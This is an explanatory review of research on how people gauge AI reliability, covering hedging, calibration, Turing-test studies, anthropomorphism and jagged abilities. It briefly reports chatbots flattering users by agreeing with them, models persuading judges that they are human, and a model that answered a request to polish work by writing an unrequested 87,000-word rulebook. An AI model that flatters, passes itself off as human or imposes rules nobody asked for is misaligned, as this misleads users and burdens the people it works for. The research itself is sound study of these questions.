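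The hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was correct, so they can't have shown people which answers were wrong, but they seem to have made people more careful. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The extra care helped overall because the system was wrong half the time. A first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the system was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the system was right. If those effects held for a better system, random hedging would do harm on balance once the system was right about three-quarters of the time. This is a rough calculation from an exploratory analysis, but it shows why a developer couldn't simply add hedges everywhere.

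### Hedges in other languages

The same hedge can have different effects in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and the person chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. Because the same people did the task in both languages, a difference from English can't be due to recruiting more trusting people for one language than for the other.

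People relied on strongly worded replies 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. People also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. This may be because hedges are so common in Japanese that they signal less doubt. When GPT-4o was prompted to express its certainty, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak, compared with about 4% in English.

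The researchers also measured how often strongly worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, the rate was 11% in English and 15% to 16% in the other three languages. They multiplied these rates by the reliance rates to estimate the risk, per strongly worded answer, that a user would rely on an error. The risk was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These estimates leave out how often the model uses strong wording, so they don't show that Japanese users are worse off overall. They also combine error rates on exam questions with reliance rates on geography questions.

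Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked speakers of seven languages how confident a model seemed in its answer. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest expressions of confidence as more confident than most others did, while Japanese speakers read the strongest ones as less confident. The Japanese result does not necessarily conflict with the high reliance that Rathi and colleagues found, because someone can discount the word "definitely" and still decide not to look the answer up. With only seven to ten raters per language, the differences may also partly reflect who took part.

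### When a model's confidence is worth following

Expressed confidence is still useful if a model hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong, because users can then choose which answers to check. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers, 80 with 95% confidence and 20 with 60%. It will get about 4 of the 80 wrong and about 8 of the 20. A user who checks only the 20 less confident answers will therefore find about 8 of the 12 errors, whereas checking 20 answers at random would find two or three.

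This argument is sound, but it depends on discrimination as well as calibration, since a model that gave 88% confidence every time would be no more help than Ben. The confidence also has to be put into words for the user, which can distort it. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by verbal hedges and then percentages stated by the model.

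*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial models were overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks, where users most need a warning, and underconfident on the easiest.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) had 15 models state their confidence on 200 questions. It scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower scores are better. Two models beat the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline of random guessing with calibrated confidence. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally helped, and Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. But newer models weren't always better calibrated, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Someone who compares two systems by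 how sure they sound could easily prefer the worse one.

Asking a chatbot whether it is sure brings in another bias. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models a multiple-choice question with an answer, and asked how confident they were in it. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On average, confidence in the same answer was higher when it appeared as the model's own:

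- by 15.8 percentage points when the researchers read it off from the probability of "true";
- by 18.1 points when the model stated a percentage;
- by 26.8 points when the model chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high".

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The researchers tried all four options for every question, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it would probably not have chosen. Only one option can be right, so confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Across the open models, the average total ranged from 198% to 315% for answers presented as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% for answers presented as the user's.

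Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's own when asking the model for its confidence. This improved calibration on average with all three methods. A user could try this by pasting an answer into a new conversation. It may not show which answers to check, though, because confidence in right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

The same researchers traced most of the miscalibration in token probabilities to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. That training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13. Human ratings may contribute to the miscalibration, since the raters studied by Hosking and colleagues gave cautious answers lower ratings.

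It is still unclear whether users benefit from the better calibration of some recent models, because the experiments on readers' trust used models from 2024 or earlier. The gains from three simple phrases in the study by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people can use information about a model's confidence when they receive it, but by default they often don't receive it. Rathi and colleagues report that models rarely express confidence in words unless prompted, and that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. Developers also have a commercial reason to leave out first-person hedges if these make people less willing to use the product.

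## Do human-like behaviour and presentation change how intelligent a system seems?

A developer can give a chatbot a name, a warm voice or a habit of agreeing with people without making it more capable. If the system then seems more intelligent, people are taking human-like features as signs of ability. The usual explanation is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as understanding or intention to something that isn't human. The standard example is a program from the 1960s.

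### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote one of the first chatbots between 1964 and 1966. *ELIZA* (1966) explains that the program looked for keywords in what a user typed and applied the rules attached to them. A separate script supplied the keywords and rules. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who turns patients' remarks into questions.

If a user typed "You are very helpful," the program picked out the highest-ranking keyword and swapped "you" for "I", which gave "I are very helpful". It then checked for the pattern "I are", kept the words that followed, and added them to a ready-made opening to produce "What makes you think I am very helpful?" The same rule would have turned "You are very glorbish" into "What makes you think I am very glorbish?" When the program found no keyword, it typed something like "Please go on" or went back to an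 earlier remark.

The therapist's role hid how little information the program had. A therapist can ask a patient to say more about her mother without knowing anything about the mother, and Weizenbaum chose the role partly because he then didn't have to give the program any knowledge of the world.

Weizenbaum reported that some users became emotionally attached to ELIZA and believed it understood them, even after he told them otherwise. His secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private. He wrote in 1966 that ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding". Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) call this remark prescient in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*. People now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to see understanding in simple programs.

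These stories are weak evidence, because Weizenbaum didn't count how many users reacted this way and had no comparison group. A user could also want privacy without thinking that the program understood her, just as someone might when writing in a diary. The stories suggest that a simple program can draw people in quickly, but not that users would have trusted it with a difficult task.

### Manners towards computers

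In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford ran controlled experiments on whether people apply social rules to machines, under the slogan "computers are social actors". In one, a computer taught people some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. People who rated the computer's performance on that same computer gave higher ratings than those who used a different computer or paper, as though they were sparing its feelings. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied that they would ever do this.

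The result may reflect people's politeness more than their beliefs. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about ratings that users give a chatbot in its own chat window.

In another of the group's experiments, forty people used computers that had either a male or a female recorded voice. They rated the female-voiced computer as more informative about love and relationships, and the male-voiced one as more informative about computers, although the voice had no bearing on what either computer could teach.

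Such habits can fade. When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in a 2023 paper, people no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may hold only for new technology. Chatbots give far stronger social cues than a 1990s desktop, though, so people may not get used to them in the same way.

### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game that turns this kind of impression into a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person. Compared with an informal impression, the game adds a real human for comparison and a way to count mistakes. But it has no fixed questions and judges can decide on any grounds, so the result is still a collection of informal impressions.

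Turing thought that the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing, and offered the imitation game as a replacement. Its typed conversation hides irrelevant features such as looks and voice, and lets the judge raise almost any subject, from chess to poetry. Turing answered the objection that a machine might converse well without really thinking by arguing that nobody can observe another person's thinking either. We assume that other people think because of how they behave, so he saw no good reason to hold machines to a stricter standard.

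In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) tested 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes. The median test had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. The language models received one of two prompts. The shorter prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave some background, such as recent news. The other added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen later ran 15-minute tests with 205 more people, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

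The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. At 50%, they are doing no better than a coin toss.

| Machine | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | – |

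With a persona set out in a paragraph about slang and shyness, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human, over the real person, in almost three games out of four. Without the persona, it won about half as often. The paragraph can't have doubled the model's knowledge or reasoning skill. GPT-4o could write working programs, but it did no better than ELIZA, which could do little more than rearrange a user's words. These win rates would therefore be a very poor way to rank the systems by general capability.

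One reason is that judges rarely tested for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about subjects such as opinions, emotions and humour in 50%, but asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often cited the style of the writing (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). The explanation that one of the two had not known something was among those that most often accompanied a correct choice. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by displaying knowledge. A judge who is looking for the human will treat a fast, expert answer as a sign of a machine, so a very capable system has to hide some of its ability in order to pass as human.

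Judges would pick ELIZA as the human 23% of the time if they recognised it as a machine in 54% of games and guessed in the rest, so its 23% doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of them found it impressive. Some also chose it because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

### Is passing just a matter of tricks?

Jones and Bergen argue that a model can't pass by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person about half the time. ELIZA's failure partly supports them, since it shows that a machine needs to hold a coherent conversation. But if judges take slang as a sign of a human, a model told to use slang could beat a person who writes neatly.

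In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected Finnish to be harder for a model than English, partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from the formal written language. They let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for playing a human and ran 36 games in Finland with no time limit. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Judges also gave a verdict and a reason after each question. When they relied on language, most often on colloquial wording, they were wrong significantly more often than right. They did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes.

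Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing because the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. That standard is easy to meet with only 36 games, and the result is compatible with judges who are right about two-thirds of the time in the long run. The result for GPT-4.5 is much stronger, because judges judged it to be the human significantly more often than they did the actual person.

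Judges can also fail to tell two texts apart when they differ in many ways. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed more than 3,800 people pairs of answers to questions about short stories, with one answer in each pair written by a human and the other by a GPT model. People picked out the AI's answer better than chance, but they did worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. Yet a simple statistical model using features such as typos and punctuation could separate the human answers from GPT-5's about 92% of the time. In lens model terms, the judges made poor use of highly informative cues (a high Re).

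Experience with chatbots seems to help only a little. In Jones and Bergen's games, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use reliably predicted a judge's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent users were better at spotting GPT-5's answers when asked to pick the AI, but not when asked to pick the human.

Turing predicted that in the year 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction is separate from the test itself, though people sometimes describe the test as requiring a machine to fool 30% of judges in five minutes. By the prediction's measure, even GPT-4.5 without a persona succeeds, since judges were right 64% of the time, while ELIZA narrowly fails at 77%. In a mass online game also described in the paper, more than 1.5 million players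 chatted with a single partner for two minutes and decided whether it was human. They were right in 68% of all games and in 60% of games against a bot.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a perfect performance in conversation wouldn't prove intelligence. In his example, a team of programmers writes down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and stores the list in a machine. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as the current one has and prints the next line. It would do as well as the programmers could, but only by looking things up. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it, and that the intelligence in this case belongs to the programmers.

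One reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If a judge can send any of a million sensible messages at each turn, a table for ten turns needs 10^60 entries, far more than the Earth's roughly 10^50 atoms. Block could accept this, because the machine only has to be conceivable to challenge the idea that intelligence is just a matter of behaving a certain way.

The reply works better if passing the Turing test is treated as evidence of intelligence rather than its definition. A computer of realistic size that handles questions nobody listed in advance must have some general way of working out answers. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has defended the test with a similar argument. Segersven and Henttonen add that critics who dismiss passing as mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes.

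That seems right for a long and searching conversation. It is less convincing for four minutes of small talk, because a model's training text contains many versions of the same exchanges. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to spot the machine, and they suggest that the training text makes such answers easy to imitate. Their judges were also lay people with no special reward for being right, so experts with stronger incentives might do better.

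A pass in these experiments is good evidence that a system can keep up a character and meet a stranger's expectations in a short chat, which matters a great deal for fraud and impersonation. It is weak evidence that the system can do other tasks, such as preparing a tax return. A fail is even weaker evidence about those abilities, because a model can fail just by sounding like an AI.

### Machine, tool or companion

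To measure how a cue affects people's impressions, researchers need to change the cue while keeping the system's ability the same. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) did this with short videos. The researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or one that presented language models as machines that predict words, as useful tools, or as companions. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

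| Rating | Companion video | All other groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each, though the emotional ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale. Some viewers may have just repeated what they heard, but the overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned.

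Seeing the models as having more of a mind didn't go with greater trust in them. People who saw the tool video reported the most trust in the models' output, at 4.77, compared with 4.31 for those who saw the companion video. The tool video also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted, without changing how much of a mind they thought it had.

Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people, who also answered eight hard factual questions with help from a made-up system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The videos had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with Theta overall, which ranged from 74% to 77% across the groups. Whether an answer contradicted itself had a much larger effect, as people agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the self-contradictory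 ones. The machine video made people a little warier of the contradictory answers, and they agreed with 57% of them.

Using the system also seems to weaken the effect of the framing. Among people who saw the companion video, those who rated language models after working with Theta gave them 5.41 for cognitive capacities, while those who rated them first gave 5.83. So the framing may affect people's opinions of AI in general more than how they use a particular answer.

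Seeing an AI system as intelligent and seeing it as having feelings can relate to trust in opposite ways. In an experiment, Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming asked 410 people what mental states they thought a language model had, and then let them revise their decisions after reading its advice. People who thought the model was more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who thought it had more feelings and experiences took less. These are correlations, so they don't show that making a chatbot seem emotional would make people ignore it. But they are evidence against treating anthropomorphism as one thing that always increases trust.

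### Delay and voice

People may take a pause as a sign of thought. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do three writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o. The first word of each reply appeared after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and each person had the same delay throughout.

People rated the replies as more thoughtful when they arrived after 9 or 20 seconds (6.09 and 6.11 out of 7) than after 2 seconds (5.76). They also rated them as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19). Both differences between 2 and 9 seconds are fairly small, at about 0.3 standard deviations. The delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings, including whether the model understood the task and whether people trusted it. With seven ratings to test, the result for usefulness could easily be due to chance,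 and the one for thoughtfulness is borderline.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% put it down to the AI thinking or processing, while 14% suspected a technical problem. Tan and colleagues didn't ask anyone about intelligence, although the headline of NYU Tandon's *Faster Isn't Better* says that slower chatbots seem "more intelligent". Their closest measure was thoughtfulness, and the null result on understanding suggests that people didn't think the slower system was much more able.

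Users have some reason to see a pause as a sign of effort, because many models reason for longer on hard questions and often answer better as a result. But a pause can also come from a busy server, and users usually can't tell the cause.

A voice may have a clearer effect on how accurate people think a system is. Michelle Cohn and colleagues had 2,165 people use a simulated language model that gave its answers either as text alone or as text with speech, and referred to itself as either "I" or "the system". People who both read and heard the answers saw the system as more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. Saying "I" also raised the accuracy ratings, but only in one of the contexts the researchers tested.

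The effect of a name is harder to assess because experimenters often combine names with other human-like features. Reinecke and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice. Because the car had all three, the effect of the name alone can't be determined.

### Agreement and flattery

People like computers that praise them, even when they know the praise means nothing. In 1997, B. J. Fogg and Nass had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. Some knew that the computer's praise had nothing to do with how well they had played. Compared with people who received neutral feedback, they still thought they had done better and thought more highly of the computer. People who believed the praise was sincere responded similarly.

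Modern chatbots can flatter users in a less obvious way, by agreeing with them. Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments in which a total of 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. People preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them, and saw the agreeable ones as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments, with 1,604 people, on advice about personal conflicts. Participants rated flattering answers more highly and had more trust in the model that gave them, although those answers also made them surer that they were in the right and less willing to make peace. Developers can encourage this flattery if they train models on users' approval. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering.

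It can be reasonable to think better of a system that agrees with you. Suppose Maria is 80% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question. She thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a strong one that is right 90% of the time or a weak one that is right 60% of the time. The strong one would agree with her 74% of the time and the weak one 56%. If the chatbot agrees, the chance that it is the strong one rises from 50% to 57%, and if it disagrees, the chance falls to 37%.

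This reasoning works only if the chatbot reaches its answer independently. If it agrees with whatever Maria seems to believe, its agreement isn't evidence of its ability. She can check by opening a new conversation and presenting the opposite view as her own. If the chatbot agrees with that too, she should disregard its earlier agreement.

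## How far can people generalise from the few answers they have seen?

Someone who checks a chatbot's answer and finds it right has learned how it does on one question. To decide what else to use it for, she has to guess how it will do on questions she hasn't asked. People make such guesses about each other fairly well, partly because someone who knows a rare fact about a subject usually knows the common ones too. People seem to apply much the same rules to machines, but those rules are less reliable for machines.

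### From one question to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this kind of guess the human generalisation function. The function takes one question and a system's answer to it, and returns a person's confidence that the same system will answer another question correctly.

Researchers used an online survey to measure how people generalise from a language model's answers. Each person judged 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, they first estimated the chance that a model would answer one question correctly, then saw a model's answer to the other and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name the models. It collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks, on subjects from literature and law to logic puzzles.

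In a pilot with random pairs of questions, people usually didn't revise their estimates. That seems sensible, since most random pairs have little to do with each other. The researchers therefore ran the main survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs in the next.

BERT became a fairly good model of how people generalise. On 492 new pairs, its AUC for identifying those that had changed most people's minds was 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. A formula based only on whether the answer people saw was right had an AUC of 0.60. BERT's predictions also suggest that mistakes affect people more than successes do. For random pairs, it predicted an average 46% chance that someone would revise an estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

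A system can do at least as well as another on every question and still serve people worse, if it leads them to trust it on questions it gets wrong. Vafa and colleagues imagine one system that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who recognises the first system's limits asks it ten arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The second seems able to do any mathematics, so the user asks it ten questions of each of the three kinds, and it gets 20 right and 10 wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user was better off with the weaker system.

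The researchers looked for this pattern in eight models, the strongest of which was GPT-4, using BERT's predictions in place of people's actual confidence. They scored each question like this:

score = y·b + α·(1 − y)·(1 − b)

Here b is the predicted confidence that the model will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. α sets how much misplaced trust matters. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on a system whenever she is at least 50% confident that it will be right, and an α of 99 suits one who needs to be 99% confident. The researchers then divided each model's average score by the highest score it could have had.

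GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold, at 0.569, and the worst at the 99% threshold, at 0.379, though the best score there was only 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for a difference between models is weak. With α at 99, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong. The figures therefore imply that people would have had roughly 62% confidence in GPT-4 on the questions it failed, and 61% in Alpaca, a much weaker model that had the best score. GPT-4 failed fewer questions, but this barely improves its score. More strikingly, predicted confidence averaged more than 60% for every model on the questions it failed.

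### Hard for people, hard for machines?

People often judge what a system's answer means by how hard the question would be for a person. This works well for judging people. Suppose a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 10%. The weak student is 20 times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem, but only 2.25 times as likely to fail a hard one. The strong student is six times as likely to solve a hard problem, but only 1.2 times as likely to solve an easy one. Failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones are therefore the best evidence of a student's ability.

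Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge machines in the same way. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured difficulty by the share of adults who got each one wrong. The 2023 version of ChatGPT they used got 82% right, and the adults 67%. But ChatGPT failed about as often on the easiest problems as on the hardest, so failing an easy problem was no stronger a sign that it would fail others than failing a hard one.

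The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's results gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, so they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. They then saw its result on one problem and revised their prediction for another. A success raised their confidence by about 13 points more if the problem was hard than if it was easy, and a failure lowered it by about 5 points more if the problem was easy. (These figures apply the study's estimated slopes to the average gaps in difficulty.) Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection.

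For someone who knows nothing about an AI system, it may be reasonable to guess that problems hard for people are also hard for the system. This assumption does more harm if people keep it after seeing how the system performs. In a second experiment, 117 participants each chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI system, and saw the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems.

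When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants settled on the best policy and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", those shares were 73% and 15%. The groups were small, and the researchers chose the success rates to tempt people into overusing the AI, so these shares are weak evidence about ordinary use. But after 60 rounds of feedback, more than most users get, many people still kept to the wrong policy.

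Projection can also put people off a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents mistakes by Dewey, a parenting chatbot that usually gives useful answers. The mistakes were about equally useless, but some were ones a person might make, like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were stranger, like answering the same question with advice on baby food. Of those who saw the more human mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones.

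In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that models tended to make more errors on tasks that people expected to be harder. They tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and editing tasks. Their results may differ from Dreyfuss and Raux's because the range of difficulty was different. Zhou and colleagues' additions went up to 100 digits, and the school problems included nothing comparable.

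Even so, almost no task was easy enough for the models to be fully reliable. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on tasks of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. In lens model terms, a task's difficulty for humans was a valid cue for where errors were more common, but users couldn't rely on it to decide where to stop checking. Zhou and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a model add 50-digit numbers, starts using it as a calculator, and then gets a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92".

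These results are for models that are now out of date, but people may still generalise in the same way. The best recent test, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found less projection than its designers expected. In it, 577 Americans each saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a $0.50 reward if it succeeded.

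More failures lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids differed by only about $0.01 between failures on easy diagrams and failures on hard ones, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error includes an effect about as large as that of two extra failures, so this isn't strong evidence against projection. On a separate questionnaire about how useful people expect AI to be, failures on easy diagrams did lower ratings more than failures on hard ones.

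Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of errors if the pattern is clear to them. In their experiment it was easy to spot because every failure was at one end of the scale. Ordinary chatbot users have to work out the pattern from scattered mistakes on very different tasks.

### Jagged ability

An AI system has jagged abilities if it does well on some tasks and badly on others that seem about as hard. The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) describe in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

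On product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. On a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that AI improved the perceived quality of the recommendations on this task but made them less accurate.

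The researchers designed the business case to make GPT-4 fail, so the drop doesn't show how often consultants would run into such a task. The drop does suggest that skilled professionals couldn't reliably tell which tasks the model would get wrong.

People may expect an AI system's abilities to be more even than they are. In an earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This is compatible with the finding that people rarely generalise between random questions, because someone can think that a sitcom question has no bearing on arithmetic and still expect a system that explains an idea well to be able to apply it.

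People can also be wrong to expect that a model that passes one test of a concept will pass others. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites work by Mancoridis and colleagues on what they call "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that would be easy for a person who understood the concept. For example, a model might define "metaphor" correctly but do badly at deciding which texts contain one.

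The areas where models are weak have changed as models have improved. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review from July 2026, concludes that leading models have overtaken human experts on a broad range of well-defined tasks with checkable answers. It lists the remaining human advantages as reliability on long tasks, real novelty, calibration, learning from little data and physical work.

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who co-wrote the consultants' study, tried out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He thinks its gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. He asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major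 errors, but the first version was dull and the second was childish. The model also wrote confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It didn't notice any of these problems itself, though it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of the same post, describes another lapse of judgment. Mollick had the model lead a group of AI agents that built 328 virtual worlds in two days, then told it to stop and polish them. It responded by setting up a bureaucracy with an 87,000-word rulebook.

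A newer, stronger model isn't necessarily better at everything. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for hard, long or complex tasks but still prefers the smaller Opus 5.5 for editing.

A list of test questions reveals wrong sums more easily than gaps in taste and judgment. Mollick noticed that the course website was dull by looking at it, which a fact-check would not have revealed. But a reader who knew little about poetry would probably have missed the weak readings.

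### What a few tries can show

Even with perfectly even abilities, a handful of tries would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a system has a success rate p on some kind of task, and a user tries it on n tasks drawn at random. The chance that it succeeds every time is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the success rate at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance:

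pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For five successes in five tries, this gives 0.55. A system that fails almost half the time could still succeed five times in a row, though that would be unlikely.

| Tries, all successful | Lower bound on success rate | Failure rate not ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |

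If most systems on the market handle a kind of task well, the true success rate of one that succeeds five times out of five is probably much higher than the lower bound of 55%. But for work where one failure in ten would be unacceptable, even twenty good results aren't enough by themselves.

The same calculation applies to failures. Five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, so a user who gives up then may be abandoning a useful system. Comparisons between systems are even less reliable. If two equally good systems attempt five tasks each and get eight of the ten right in total, there is a 44% chance that one gets all five right and the other only three.

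Small samples become less useful as models improve, because the remaining failures are rarer. A system that fails 2% of the time has a 33% chance of failing at least once in 20 tries. Most people who test it that way will see no failures, and they won't be able to distinguish it from a system that fails a tenth as often.

### Demonstrations and favourite questions

All of these figures assume that the tries are random draws from the tasks that matter to the user, which demonstrations are not. A system that succeeds 20% of the time will produce five successes in about 25 tries. Someone who sees only those five and calculates a lower bound of 55% on the success rate will badly overestimate the system.

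People who show off AI systems often have good reasons to be selective. Mollick (2026) explained in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, published in June, that many of an earlier model's most impressive results would interest only a few of his readers, so he also showed them some games. For his November post, he asked Fable 5.2 to make "the most impressive thing" he could share. Downes (2026), commenting briefly on that post in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called it a convincing demonstration of how capable AI has become, but could not afford to test Fable.

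Downes's conclusion is reasonable within limits. One real success is enough to show that a system can do something, and Mollick says that the video and some of the other results came from a single prompt. He also describes what went wrong, which makes his account more informative than a set of highlights. But he chose the challenges, so readers can't tell from them how often Fable would succeed on their own tasks. Companies similarly choose which results to announce.

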